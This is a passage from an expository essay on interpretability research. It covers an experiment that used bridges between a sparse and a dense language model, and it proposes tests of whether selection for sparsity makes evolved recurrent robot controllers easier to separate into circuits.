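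OpenAI's researchers instead trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate activity between them. In the sparse model, they changed a channel that represented the type of quotation mark, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. A similar intervention on a second task had a weaker effect. These results are better evidence about the dense model than matching outputs, because the interventions changed activity inside the dense model itself. However, they covered only one channel in each of two tasks, so they support individual parts of the explanation and not the whole circuit.

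### Recurrent networks selected for sparsity

None of these experiments establishes whether selection for sparsity makes an evolved recurrent network separable. Clune and colleagues penalized wiring during evolution, but their networks had no feedback. The swimming robots had feedback but evolved without a wiring penalty, and the replay with the feedback removed did not test how a robot would behave. Nadizar and colleagues come closest, because they ran the pruned controllers in their simulated robots. They measured speed, adaptability and behaviour, which can show that the remaining connections are sufficient but not that they work as they did before pruning.

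A direct test would be to evolve two sets of CTRNNs for the same task, one with a connection cost and one without, matched for performance. The experimenter would then find the smallest sufficient circuit in each network, using the same substitutes and letting the circuit control the body. If the connection cost made networks more separable, the circuits in networks evolved with it should use a smaller share of their network's connections. Comparing raw numbers of connections would be misleading, since a sparse network has fewer to begin with.

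An experimenter could also use evolution to condense an existing controller. They would add a penalty for connections, continue evolving the network until its wiring was sparse, and work out how the descendant performs the behaviour. They could then test the explanation's predictions by making the same interventions in the ancestor. If silencing the descendant's memory neuron destroys its memory, but silencing the corresponding neuron in the ancestor does not, the circuit explains only the descendant.
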